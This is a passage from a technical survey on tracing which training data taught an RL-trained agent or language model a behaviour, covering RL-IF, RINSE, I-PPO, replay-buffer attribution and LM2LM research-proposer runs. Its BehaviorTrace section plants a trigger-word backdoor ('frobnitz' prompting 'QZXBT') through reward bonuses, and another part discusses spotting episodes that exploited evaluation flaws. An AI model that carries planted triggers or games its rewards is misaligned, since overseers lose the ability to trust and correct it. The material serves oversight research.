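### Following an effect into later rounds

A transition that looks harmful in its own round can turn out to be useful in later rounds. *RL-IF* gives two examples from LunarLander, a simulation in which the agent learns to land a spacecraft. The researchers removed individual transitions from training and measured the effect after different numbers of rounds. In one of the two examples, the action stabilised the lander. Scores from a single round also tended to overestimate the long-term value of transitions late in an episode.

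*RL-IF* therefore estimates the effect on the final agent of removing one use of a transition, while allowing the changed agent to collect different data afterwards. This is a recollection effect in Rege's sense. The estimate follows a small change in the weights, $v$, through the rest of training. If an update with learning rate $\eta$ and $b$ transitions used the transition $z$, removing it changes the weights by

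$$v=\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(\theta,z),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\theta$ the weights before the update. Let $v_0$ be the change at the start of a later round, and $v_j$ the change after update $j$ of that round. Then

$$v_j=\Big(I-\frac{\eta}{b}H_j\Big)v_{j-1}-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x\big(s_x^\top v_0\big)\,g_x.$$

The first term is the optimization effect, and it is calculated the same way as in unrolled differentiation on fixed data. $H_j$ is the sum of the Hessians of the losses of the transitions in the update. The second term is the sampling effect. For each transition $x$ in the update, $g_x$ is the gradient of its loss and $s_x$ is the gradient of the log-probability that the agent produces it.

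The sampling term depends on $v_0$ because the agent collects all of a round's data with the weights it has at the start of that round. The product $s_x^\top v_0$ estimates how much more likely the changed agent would have been to produce transition $x$. If the estimate is 2%, the formula gives the gradient of $x$ 2% more weight. The round that used $z$ has no sampling term because the agent collected that round's data before training on $z$.

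This is a first-order version of the importance ratios described earlier. It adds small corrections instead of multiplying ratios, which avoids the enormous products of the exact method. However, it is accurate only if the removal changes the agent slightly. The final score is $\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top v$, with $v$ taken after the last update. A single pass backwards from the target gives the scores of all transitions.

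An earlier version of the idea, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, kept all later data fixed and so estimated only the replay effect. Its scores correlated strongly with retraining on the same fixed data. *RL-IF* includes a similar test over one to five rounds. TracIn agreed well with retraining over one round but not over longer periods, while the new method's agreement fell only slowly.

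Predicting what happens when the agent collects new data is harder. Removing one transition usually had too small an effect to measure, so the researchers removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 transitions each, the number the agent collects in one round. They retrained the agent 32 times for each subset, using new data that the changed agent collected, and then calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS) across the subsets. The two tasks were Ant and HalfCheetah, in which simulated legged robots learn to run.

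| Method | LDS on Ant | LDS on HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Optimization term only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Both terms | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Following the effect through later updates clearly helped on both tasks. But a rank correlation of about 0.2 is low, even allowing for noise in the retraining results. An overseer would get some idea of which large groups of data mattered, but could have very little confidence about any one episode.

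### Filtering over several rounds

*RL-IF* also describes a filter called RINSE. The agent trains normally for up to five rounds, stopping early if its performance falls. RINSE then scores all the data from those rounds and removes some of the transitions with negative scores. It restores the weights the agent had before those rounds and trains it again on the remaining data. RINSE uses only the optimization term, which takes less computation.

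On six simulated tasks, RINSE needed an average of 42.8% fewer rollouts than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance. The highest average reward on Ant rose from 734 to 1,643. Scoring and retraining added 62% to 128% to the running time of each round, so RINSE reduced total time by less than it reduced rollouts. On Ant and FrozenLake, it took slightly longer than PPO overall.

Spending compute on scoring could be more worthwhile for a research agent than in a simulated robot task, where collecting data takes almost no time. A research agent's experiments take far more compute than the scoring.

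In the language-model test, the researchers again trained GPT-Neo to avoid toxic text. The model continued each prompt with 30 tokens, and a classifier rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers then measured toxicity with a different classifier and prompts from another dataset. RINSE reduced toxicity to a given level more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as the filter by Hu and colleagues. At the same level of toxicity, its text was no less fluent or varied than text from ordinary training. The researchers ran each method with three seeds.

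These rollouts are far shorter than the research agent's outputs, which can reach 8,192 tokens. RINSE also looked only two rounds ahead in this test, and in a test on two of the robot tasks, looking more than about five rounds ahead brought no further benefit. We can therefore infer little from the method's success about effects that last for dozens of rounds.

### How large is the sampling effect?

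Hu and colleagues warned that ignoring an item's effect on later data could produce errors that grow exponentially from round to round. *RL-IF* found almost no difference when it included this effect through a sampling term, which changed the LDS by no more than 0.001 on Ant and HalfCheetah.

However, the comparison covered only two consecutive rounds, so the changed agent had little chance to collect different data. The subsets were also chosen at random, so even with thousands of transitions removed, the mix of actions stays nearly the same and the agent is unlikely to explore very differently afterwards. Removing all the early LayerNorm successes would change the mix directly.

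The comparison also tests only an estimate of the sampling effect. The estimate accounts for changes in which action the agent chooses in each state, but not for changes in which states it reaches. This omission could be important for a walking robot. It would matter less for an agent like that of Si and colleagues, which always starts from the same prompt and produces its whole idea as one output.

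One of the paper's own experiments had a different result. On FrozenLake, the researchers compared the estimates with the measured effects of removing individual transitions, again with new data from the changed agent. The correlation was 0.687 with both terms, 0.461 with the optimization term alone, and 0.538 for TracIn. The sampling term appears to have helped here, but the result is only suggestive because the last two correlations have standard errors of about 0.16.

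The FrozenLake agent had a learning rate 50 times higher than the two robots' and a much less sharply curved loss. Unlike the robots, it also had no KL penalty, the term that discourages an agent from moving away from its previous policy. A strong penalty and small updates keep each batch of data similar to the last, which may be why the sampling effect was so small for the robots. *RL-IF* cautions that this small effect "need not hold universally" and leaves open when the effect becomes dominant.

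The theory in the paper does not settle the matter for long runs either. For each later round $t$, let $\rho_t$ limit the size of the sampling effect relative to the optimization effect. Over many rounds, the accumulated difference is at most

$$\prod_t(1+\rho_t)-1,$$

measured against the largest effect that optimization alone could have. The paper's reassuring result assumes that the learning rate keeps falling, so that after 67 rounds it is 1/67 of its value in the first. If $\rho_t$ starts at 1% and falls at the same rate, the limit after 67 rounds is about 5%. With a constant learning rate and $\rho_t$ fixed at 1%, it is 95%. These are upper limits, and the true difference may be far smaller, but a constant learning rate removes the guarantee.

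The sampling effect could build up in a run that collapses onto a few ideas. Suppose that removing some early successes lowers the share of LayerNorm proposals from 45% to 40%. In a batch of 128 ideas, that is about six fewer LayerNorm proposals, which would be hard to notice in a test with one later batch. If the gap stayed the same for 67 epochs, the agent would propose and receive rewards for about 430 fewer LayerNorm experiments. The gap could also widen, because each missing success means one less update in favour of LayerNorm, or it could close if other successes soon teach the agent the same thing. A two-round test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

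### Choosing data for reasoning models

Other groups have applied similar scores to language models that learn to solve problems through RL. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) scored complete rollouts. They took a set of solutions written or preferred by people and calculated the gradient that would make the model more likely to produce them. Their method, I-PPO, removes any rollout whose gradient points against this one and weights the rest in proportion to their scores.

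Experiments with I-PPO covered five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. I-PPO did significantly better than the alternatives in 36 of 45 comparisons. For example, the smallest model solved 46.1% of a set of school mathematics problems with I-PPO, compared with 40.3% with PPO. The error estimates come from repeated runs of each trained model, so they may leave out differences between training seeds. Some of the gain may also come from the human solutions that I-PPO used to guide RL, which ordinary PPO did not use.

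A result more relevant to an overseer is that, among rollouts with correct answers, those with negative scores more often contained faulty reasoning. Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o look for faulty logic, meaningless steps and skipped calculations in these rollouts, and a check of 100 labels found 93% agreement with human judgments. The reward could not have revealed these faults because it depended only on the final answer. A similar score might help find research episodes that got a good result by exploiting a flaw in the evaluation, provided the overseer had some examples of sound experiments for comparison.

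In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) scored prompts instead of rollouts. Generating new rollouts took about nine times as long as computing and applying the gradients, so they reused rollouts that the model had produced before RL and reweighted them to approximate what the current model would do. At each stage of training, they kept the 10% of prompts whose gradients were most similar to those of a small validation set. A 1.5-billion-parameter model then needed 2.66 times fewer steps than with all the data, and a little under half the total time.

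This approach cannot explain the collapse in the runs by Si and colleagues, because each task had only one prompt. It also gives no information about prompts on which the original model's rollouts all succeeded or all failed, because every advantage is then zero. For a research agent, the reused rollouts come from before training, so they might contain few examples of a kind of experiment that the agent learned to propose during RL.

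Zhu and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that compressing the full gradients by random projection preserved only about 13% of each gradient's closest neighbours, little better than chance. Keeping only a random tenth of the entries before the projection raised this to nearly 80%. They suspect that the projection amplified rounding errors. Anyone who stores projected gradients from a long run would need to check that neighbours are preserved before discarding the originals.

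Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning*, ask how removing an example would change the final training reward. To make the calculation practical, they reduce this to a comparison between the example's gradient and the average gradient of all the examples. *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* also scores examples by how well their gradients agree, and recalculates the scores at every step because an example's value changes as the model learns.

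### Agents that reuse old experience

PPO discards each batch after one round, but some agents keep their experience in a *replay buffer* and train on it many times. Measuring leave-one-out effects then requires retraining the agent once for every item in the buffer. In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoid this retraining by giving each item its own random mask, which switches off about half of the network whenever the agent trains on that item. They then estimate the item's influence by switching on only the half that was switched off during training on that item, which has never trained on it directly, and measuring how the agent's performance changes.

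For a simulated humanoid robot, this took about a day, whereas they estimated that retraining for each item would have taken 462 days. They also used the method to improve poorly performing agents by finding harmful items and using the half of the network that had not learned from them.

The evidence for the accuracy of the scores is weaker. Hiraoka and colleagues checked whether the half that had trained on an item fitted it better than the half that had not. For the network that predicts rewards, it did for more than 90% of items on all four tasks. For the network that chooses actions, the figure ranged from just over 70% to more than 90%. This shows that the masks kept an item's direct effects partly separate, but not that the scores match the results of retraining.

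Even perfect retraining, as they define it, would leave the rest of the buffer unchanged, so it would measure a replay effect. The masks also have to be in place from the start of training, so an overseer could not use this method on an agent that a developer had already trained without them.

### Why faster training is weak evidence about a preference

Most of these experiments test attribution by measuring whether the agent learns faster or performs better after filtering. That is a reasonable test of a tool for choosing data, and it shows that the scores contain useful information about the reward. But a score for reward does not explain why an agent prefers LayerNorm. Filtering can also help just by removing noisy data, such as the transitions with wrong advantages in FrozenLake, without identifying the source of any particular behaviour.

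Filtering for reward could even strengthen an unwanted preference. Suppose a GRPO group contains six simple ideas and four complex ones. All the simple ideas and one complex idea succeed and receive a reward of 1, while the other three complex ideas fail and receive 0. The successes then have an advantage of 0.65 and the failures −1.53. Suppose also that the model has a single parameter, the log-odds of proposing a simple idea, and that it currently proposes simple ideas 60% of the time.

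| Idea | Number | Push towards simple ideas | Score against the average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, succeeds | 6 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Complex, succeeds | 1 | −0.39 | −0.15 |
| Complex, fails | 3 | 0.92 | 0.36 |

The average push is 0.39 towards simple ideas. The complex success is the only idea with a negative score, so a filter that compares each idea with the average would remove it, making the total push towards simple ideas 10% stronger. The filter would correctly identify the idea that conflicts with the group's average update, but removing that idea would speed up the collapse because it is the only evidence that complex ideas can work.

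The same scores could be informative with a different target. If $f$ were the log-odds of simple ideas, the table would show that the three failures accounted for about 70% of the total push. An overseer would then have a reason to investigate why complex ideas were failing, and could test the explanation by retraining without those failures.

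## Can attribution find the rollouts that taught a language model a behaviour?

A more direct test of attribution than faster training is to plant a behaviour with a known cause and check whether the scores identify that cause. Nautiyal ran this test for GRPO and found that, in most cases, a good score had a simpler explanation. The test used BehaviorTrace, an open-source set of tools for planting a behaviour, scoring the rollouts and checking for simpler explanations.

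### Planting a behaviour

The planted behaviour was to write the made-up word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained the made-up word "frobnitz". RL can only reward what a model already produces, so Nautiyal first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for 200 steps on ten examples of the behaviour. The model then trained for 1,000 steps of GRPO, with four prompts per step and four rollouts per prompt. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts received a large bonus if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should find the rollouts that received the bonus, about 1,500 of the 16,000.

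To check whether boosted rollouts cause the behaviour, Nautiyal retrained models without them in a closely matched earlier setup, then measured the share of 20 new frobnitz prompts that drew a reply containing QZXBT. Removing the boosted rollouts lowered this share by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts at random did not change it on any seed. The 0.15 drop is only three replies, but the share fell on all three seeds.

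The warm-up also contributed to the behaviour. On one seed the model still wrote the word for about 65% of the prompts after the removal, so RL had strengthened an existing tendency, as it did in the runs by Si and colleagues. The earlier setup also gave the bonus throughout training instead of only at the start, so the drops may differ in size in the main runs.

### Finding the right steps but not the right rollouts

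The first test used one gradient for each training step. Nautiyal ranked the rollouts by score, took as many from the top as there were boosted rollouts, and calculated what share of those were boosted. The last row of the table gives the share for rollouts chosen at random from the early period alone.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine or dot product with the target | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
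| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn over checkpoints | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random, whole run | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.081 |
| Random, early period only | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |

The targeted methods scored more than four times the chance level of about 0.09, which would look like a success without further controls. But ranking steps by gradient size, with no target, did about as well overall and matched or beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds. An overseer who knew only that the bonus came early could have done better than any of these methods by picking early rollouts at random.

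Within the early period, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. One gradient per step gives all 16 rollouts in the step the same score, so even a perfect ranking of the steps would have reached only 0.55 to 0.58. A method modelled on the work of Hu and colleagues, which scores only recent rollouts, found none of the boosted ones because they were no longer recent by the end of training.

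### Why gradient size points to the bonus

The success of the gradient-size control follows from how GRPO normalises rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the size of the update for a group of $G$ rollouts in which $k$ receive a reward of 1 and the rest 0. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, it is

$$g=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),$$

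where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the rewarded and unrewarded rollouts. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of four it is 0.43 when one or three rollouts get the reward, 0.5 when two do, and zero when all or none do.

Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. If the ordinary rewards in a group are equal, a bonus of 8 therefore has the same effect as a bonus of 0.08. A group produces an update only if its rollouts received different rewards, and a randomly awarded bonus makes that very likely. If each rollout has a 47% chance of the bonus, about 87% of groups of four will contain both boosted and unboosted rollouts. After step 200, a group produces an update only if the ordinary rewards differ. A large gradient therefore indicates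 an early step, whatever behaviour the bonus rewards.

The same formula implies that the boosted rollouts may not be the only correct answer. When one rollout in a group of four gets the bonus, its advantage is 1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each, so the total weight pushing the model towards the boosted rollout equals the total weight pushing it away from the others. An unboosted rollout without QZXBT would also have taught the model to write the word, because the update made leaving it out less likely.

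Length also affects gradient size. *LearnAlign* (2025) found that longer responses had smaller gradients, because the loss averages over tokens, and that matching raw gradients therefore selected much shorter responses. Reasoning became shorter during the runs in which the model collapsed onto two ideas, so if the loss averaged over tokens, rollouts with brief reasoning might get high scores just for being short. The scores would then appear to support the hypothesis that the model learned to avoid long reasoning, even if it were false.

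### Comparing rollouts from the same prompt

Nautiyal next sampled new rollouts from checkpoints at step 100 and computed a separate gradient for each one. The test was whether a method ranked rollouts containing QZXBT above others from the same group. It was scored by AUC, the probability that a rollout containing QZXBT ranks above one without it, so random ranking would score 0.5.

By step 100 the model was writing QZXBT in 82% to 93% of its responses, so it tended to give responses without the word a low probability. *Fluency*, the average log-probability per token, separated the two kinds of response at least as well as every gradient method in the same sample. On seed 2, fluency had an AUC of 0.724, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for the best targeted method.

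To remove this effect, Nautiyal adjusted the scores statistically for fluency. He also changed the target to the difference between the gradients of two sentences that differed only in whether they contained QZXBT or a neutral word. The table shows the adjusted AUCs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Ranking by | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of gradient | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) |
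| Size of gradient | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

From seed 1 alone, a researcher would conclude that the gradient's direction identifies the behaviour and its size does not. Seed 0 alone would lead to the opposite conclusion. Nautiyal had required in advance that direction clearly beat both chance and gradient size, and it did not do so on any seed.

The result changed even without retraining. The AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance, with a second set of rollouts from the seed 1 checkpoint. The confidence intervals did not capture this change because they reflect only the variation among rollouts within one sample. The behaviour also varied a lot between runs with identical settings, whose final models wrote QZXBT for 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

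This test is harsh in one respect, because a response can contain a word without having taught it to the model. Once a model writes QZXBT nine times out of ten, one more response containing it may teach the model very little, so an accurate attribution method could give that response a low score. The test shows that these scores are unreliable for recognising the behaviour in a rollout. Measuring how well they estimate influence would require retraining without individual rollouts or small groups of them.

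### Where the direction of the gradient did help

Nobody seems to have published a replication of BehaviorTrace, which appeared in October 2026. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on the other side in *GradAlign*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and replaced the rewards for half the problems with coin flips. They then selected the quarter of the problems whose GRPO gradients were closest in direction to the gradient from a small set of trusted problems.

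Only 17.8% of the selected problems had corrupted rewards, compared with 50% for random selection. Gradient size cannot explain this result, because coin-flip rewards split a group about evenly, which is where the formula above gives the largest factor. A competing method that chose problems with success rates near 50% picked corrupted ones 81.8% of the time. Cosine similarity also separated clean from corrupted problems better than the dot product, which depends on gradient size.

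But this was an easier problem than Nautiyal's. Random rewards have no consistent relation to what the model wrote, so the gradients of the corrupted problems have no consistent direction, and the method only had to distinguish problems with some signal from problems with none. It also scored whole problems, averaging over many rollouts for each. By step 100, corrupted problems had risen to 29.9% of those selected.

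Yang and colleagues measured how much the averaging matters by calculating similarity scores twice for the same problems on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using fresh responses each time. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. An overseer who has kept the original rollouts avoids part of this noise, because those rollouts are the ones that changed the model. But a target gradient estimated from sampled proposals would still vary between samples.

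Filtering experiments also give some support to gradient methods. Shu and colleagues found that removing rollouts with negative scores worked better than removing half the rollouts at random, so the scores must have picked out something useful. But they did not compare the scores with rankings by gradient size or fluency. Their target was the gradient of human-written solutions, and the rollouts with positive scores tended to contain explicit step-by-step arithmetic. The scores could therefore reflect better reasoning or just a closer resemblance to how people write out solutions.

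Gradients respond strongly to how a text is written. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and JSON. After a correction for noise, gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 when they came from different benchmarks with the same type of answer, and about zero when they came from the same benchmark with different types of answer. The pattern held for models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

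Many of the answers were a single letter or word, so the gradient could reflect little besides format. A research proposal has much more content, but an agent might still usually describe LayerNorm changes in one short sentence and learning rate changes as a list of settings. A score for "LayerNorm" could then be partly a score for short sentences. Kim and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning, but their remedy of varying format and content independently would work for research proposals too. This objection applies less to the results of Yang and colleagues, because the clean and corrupted problems came from the same collection.

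### The signal in the trigger word

Nautiyal found one result that held on all three seeds. The analysis used only the part of each response's gradient that came from the trigger word, QZXBT. It compared that part with two targets, the word's gradient where it occurred in the model's own responses and its gradient when Nautiyal placed it at the start of a reply.

| Seed | Cosine with the word in its usual context | Cosine with the word at the start of a reply |
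|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.230 | −0.027 |
| 1 | 0.114 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.295 | −0.111 |

The gradient therefore contains the direction of the behaviour, but the rest of the response can hide it. Compressing the gradients can also easily obscure the signal. Nautiyal estimates that reducing them to 128 numbers would have added noise of about 0.09 to each cosine, nearly as much as the whole signal on seed 1.

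The second target shows how much context matters. It contained the right word, but on seed 2 it pointed away from the behaviour, so using it to rank rollouts could have been worse than ranking them at random. The same could happen with a handwritten LayerNorm proposal as the target.

This is still far from finding the responsible rollouts. The gradients compared were for the same word in similar contexts, so they ought to be alike. The model also uses the same weights to read a word and to write it, which may make the signal for a single word unusually strong.

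Yu and colleagues provide stronger evidence for scoring tokens. Their tests on invented facts also showed that averaging over whole documents obscures the influence of the relevant words. Repetition made this worse. When 50 documents taught each fact instead of one, the share of the correct documents that TRAK recovered fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. In a more realistic test, they removed the top-ranked documents from a separate collection of facts and retrained the models. Most of the benefit there came from replacing the usual loss with the negative log-odds of each token, and selecting tokens added little. For TRAK, the new loss increased the drop in accuracy after retraining from 8% to 40%. For EK-FAC, the new loss and a score based on only the ten highest-scoring tokens together increased it from 30% to 46%. With the new loss already in place, selecting tokens changed the drop by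 at most six percentage points in either direction.

### Controls for an attribution claim

Nautiyal proposes a checklist of six controls for these problems. The second column shows how each one applies to Si and colleagues' pre-training run, in which every update used a single group of 128 ideas.

| Control | Application to the research agent |
|---|---|
| Rank by gradient size, without a target | Shows whether the scores merely favour epochs with many failed runs |
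| Compare chance with the best possible score | One gradient per epoch would give all 128 ideas the same score |
| Check that the gradient covers the relevant weights and tokens | The weights of the model's experts have to be included |
| Build the target where the behaviour occurs | Use proposals that the agent wrote in response to its normal prompt |
| Rank by fluency, and adjust for it | At epoch 68, 93% of ideas were of the favoured kinds, so unusual text and other kinds of idea largely coincide |
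| Repeat with several seeds and fresh samples | A single run may give the opposite answer from the next |

The gradient-size problem would take a different form in that run. A group of 128 ideas will almost never all succeed or all fail unless one outcome is very rare. If the successful ideas have nearly equal rewards, the factor in the formula is 0.5 when half the ideas fail and 0.3 when a tenth do. Gradients would therefore tend to shrink as the agent learned to avoid crashes, and early epochs would rank highly for almost any target.

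If every idea runs, the rewards differ only slightly, partly because of measurement noise, but GRPO still rescales the differences to a standard deviation of 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in the gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. A lucky measurement could push the policy as hard as a real improvement. An attribution method would correctly give that episode a high score, but an overseer would be wrong to conclude that the agent had learned from a good experiment.

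BehaviorTrace used only one small model, one made-up word and one version of GRPO. Its rollout-level tests came from a single point in training and adjusted fully for fluency for only one attribution method. None of the methods it tested followed an update through later training. MAGIC and the unrolled formula for AdamW do, and they were among the most accurate methods on fixed data. In *RL-IF*, too, TracIn predicted the effects of removal less well than a method that followed updates forward. The negative results are a strong reason to require controls, but a weaker reason to think that no method could succeed.

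A planted word also makes attribution unnecessary. Nautiyal points out that searching the early rollouts for QZXBT and checking the advantages of the matches would recover nearly all the boosted ones. Attribution would be more useful for a preference whose causes do not resemble it, such as a liking for LayerNorm that came from crashes in unrelated experiments. Token-level scores might be least helpful there, because the episodes that caused the preference may not contain any words related to it.

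### Which tokens hold a research choice?

The words that name an experiment are a tiny part of a research episode. In the runs by Si and colleagues, most of a long rollout could be reasoning. In systems where the trained model also writes the code, it may write thousands of tokens to implement a choice that took one sentence to state.

A rough calculation shows how much this could weaken the signal. Suppose the gradients of a rollout's $T$ tokens all have the same length and unrelated directions, except that $m$ of them have a cosine of $c$ with the target. The whole rollout then has a cosine of about $mc/\sqrt T$ with the target. With $c=0.23$, as on Nautiyal's first seed, one relevant token in a 100-token response gives 0.023, and five mentions of LayerNorm in an 8,192-token rollout give 0.013.

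Scoring only the mentions of LayerNorm would avoid the dilution, but it might miss the choice itself. Suppose the agent first settles on LayerNorm halfway through its reasoning, where the word has a probability of 0.4, and repeats it in the final idea, where the probability is 0.99. The gradient of a token's log-probability is $1-p$ times the gradient of its log-odds, so the factor is 0.6 for the first mention and 0.01 for the repetition. GRPO trains on log-probabilities, so nearly all of the gradient for that word comes from the first mention, when the agent could still have chosen something else.

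The log-odds loss removes this factor and treats the two mentions alike. That helped Yu and colleagues find documents that stated a fact, but here it would give too much credit to a word that repeats an earlier decision. The loss used in training is better for estimating what an episode taught the agent, even if the relevant tokens are harder to see.

An overseer can also keep all the tokens and score each part of an episode separately. An episode's dot-product score is the sum of its tokens' contributions, so software can report separate totals for the reasoning, the stated idea and the code. If most of an episode's score for LayerNorm came from the code, the overseer might suspect that the agent had learned to write simple changes reliably and had come to prefer LayerNorm as a result. The split would not be enough to confirm this, because each token's gradient also depends on the text before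 it, and deleting a passage could change the gradients of everything that follows.

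## Has an agent's research preference been traced to particular experiments?

Nautiyal knew what had caused the made-up word because he had planted it. Lin and colleagues come closest to tracing unplanted research preferences to particular experiments. Their system, LM2LM, trains a proposer on predicted results. In two cases, they connected what the proposer came to propose with a few experimental records. They did this by comparing training runs that had different records and following the reward in each, without using influence functions.

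### How a record becomes a reward

LM2LM bases its rewards on a research world model's predictions of how much each proposal would improve on a reference setup. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on real experiments in pre-training, post-training and inference. Adding records from the same setting to the prompt raised the average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from other settings helped less, raising it from 0.63 to 0.73 on pre-training tasks. On one task, the weakest of 13 language models with records (0.638) did better than the strongest without them (0.621), so the choice of records can matter more to a reward than the choice of model that predicts it.

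In LM2LM, every task is to improve the recipe for training a small language model from scratch. The gain is the drop in validation loss. The proposer is Qwen3.8-27B, and GPT-6-sol serves as the frozen world model. Training begins with 100 real records. For each prompt the proposer samples eight proposals, and the world model predicts a gain $\hat g$ for each one with all the records $M$ in its context. The main part of the reward is

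$$r=\mathrm{clip}\big(\hat g(e,a;M)/\tau_e,\,-6,\,6\big),$$

where $e$ is the task, $a$ is the proposal and $\tau_e$ puts different tasks on a common scale. Lin and colleagues add a bonus for less common ideas and penalise repeats and unworkable proposals. The update subtracts the group's average reward, as GRPO does, but does not divide by the standard deviation.

After steps 16, 40 and 64, a coding agent runs top-rated proposals, a process Lin and colleagues call *calibration*. The three rounds add 31, 38 and 31 records. By step 96, the proposer has trained on about 24,600 predicted rewards, which are based on only 200 real experiments.

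The trained proposer did well on held-out tasks, where Lin and colleagues ran every proposal. For ordinary language models, its proposals lowered the loss by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. GPT-6-sol's proposals lowered it by 6.5 without records in the prompt and by 6.2 with 300 records, while those from Qwen3.8-27B before training raised it by 7.9. Much of the trained proposer's lead came from one model family, Qwen3. Without that family, it averaged 4.4, compared with at most 3.1 for the alternatives.

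### Seven trials of a batch-size change

The first case concerns NanoChat, a family of small language models. One possible change alters the batch size, which is the number of tokens in each optimizer update. The initial records contained no trial of this change. The world model predicted a reward of about +0.7 to +0.9 for it, but its real reward on held-out prompts was about −1.46.

At the start, about 30% of the NanoChat proposals in training included this change. Its share then grew, as expected with a positive reward. In the first calibration, seven proposals that used the change were run, and five did worse than the reference setup. With those results in its context, the world model gave the change a reward of −1.66.

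Lin and colleagues also trained a proposer whose records never changed, and another whose calibration rounds tested randomly chosen proposals. The first of these random rounds did not test the batch-size change.

| Proposals tested in calibration | When the positive reward ended | Share of NanoChat training proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated | After step 16 | Peak of 45% at step 24, 8% by step 64 |
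| Random | After step 40 | Peak of 80% at step 48, 24% by step 72 |
| None | Never | 79% by step 64 |

In both calibrated runs, the share peaked eight steps after the reward changed. A short delay is expected because the proposer trains on each batch of proposals for eight steps before sampling the next. By step 96, the share was below 3% in both runs.

These are shares of training proposals, and the training prompts came to include earlier proposals with their predicted gains, so the proposer could have avoided the change just because its prompt listed a bad prediction. The held-out prompts stayed fixed and contained only real results. At step 64 the change appeared in 79% of held-out NanoChat proposals from the run with fixed records and in 7% of those from the run with top-rated calibration. Predictions in the prompt therefore can't be the main explanation, and the difference must come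 from the weights. It is about 3.9 in log-odds, more than the whole rise in the run where the model of Si and colleagues converged on two ideas.

### One good result that misled the reward

In the second case, an experiment created a preference. In the first batch of randomly chosen trials, one change replaced local attention in OLMo-3, another family of small models, with a different way of mixing information between tokens. The change improved the result by 1.43% on the one training task where it ran.

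The world model gave the change a reward of about −0.6 before this record arrived, +0.8 afterwards, and +1.2 by step 96. The change grew from 4% to 16% of OLMo proposals in training. On held-out OLMo prompts, it made up 53% of proposals, and those proposals worsened the loss by an average of 0.0164 bits per byte. In the run with top-rated calibration, the change's reward stayed negative and its share stayed below 5%.

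The token-mixing change did enough harm to explain most of the difference between the two runs. OLMo proposals averaged −6.4 with random calibration and +7.4 with top-rated calibration. If the 53% of random-calibration proposals that included the change averaged −16.4, the other 47% must have averaged about +4.9, which is much closer to the top-rated run's average.

The original result, a gain of 1.43%, came from a single run. Repeated runs of the reference setup on the three held-out OLMo tasks had standard deviations of between 0.08% and 0.43% of the loss. If the training task was about as noisy, the gain was probably real there, and the mistake was to expect it on other tasks. An overseer who checked this trial's record for errors might then find none.

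The 16% and 53% figures describe the same training run, but the prompts had different tasks and histories. An overseer who monitored only the training proposals would have seen a modest preference and could easily have missed that the change dominated on new tasks.

### How strong is the evidence?

Each comparison measures a recollection effect for a group of records, so the sampling effect is already included. The reward also shows the intermediate step. For the batch-size change, the reward turned negative after the trials, and then the share fell.

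However, the runs differ by whole batches of records, not just by the seven trials. Top-rated calibration added 24 other records in the same round. For the batch-size change, the run with random calibration serves as a partial control. It also received 31 new records after step 16, none about this change, and the reward stayed positive while the share climbed to 80%. So new records in general did not turn the reward negative. Results for some other NanoChat change could still have contributed, which could be tested by withholding the seven records and keeping the 24.

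The evidence that the preference came from the single OLMo record is weaker. Lin and colleagues identify that record because its content matches the change that the world model began to reward. Other records in the batch might also have contributed. The reward later rose from +0.8 to +1.2, so something else must have changed too, perhaps the records from later rounds or the exact form of the proposals.

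Lin and colleagues present both cases as illustrations, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often a few records redirect a proposer. Their library for ordinary language models has 40 types of change, and they would naturally show the most striking curves. The confidence intervals in their wider analysis reflect variation between held-out prompts, not between training runs.

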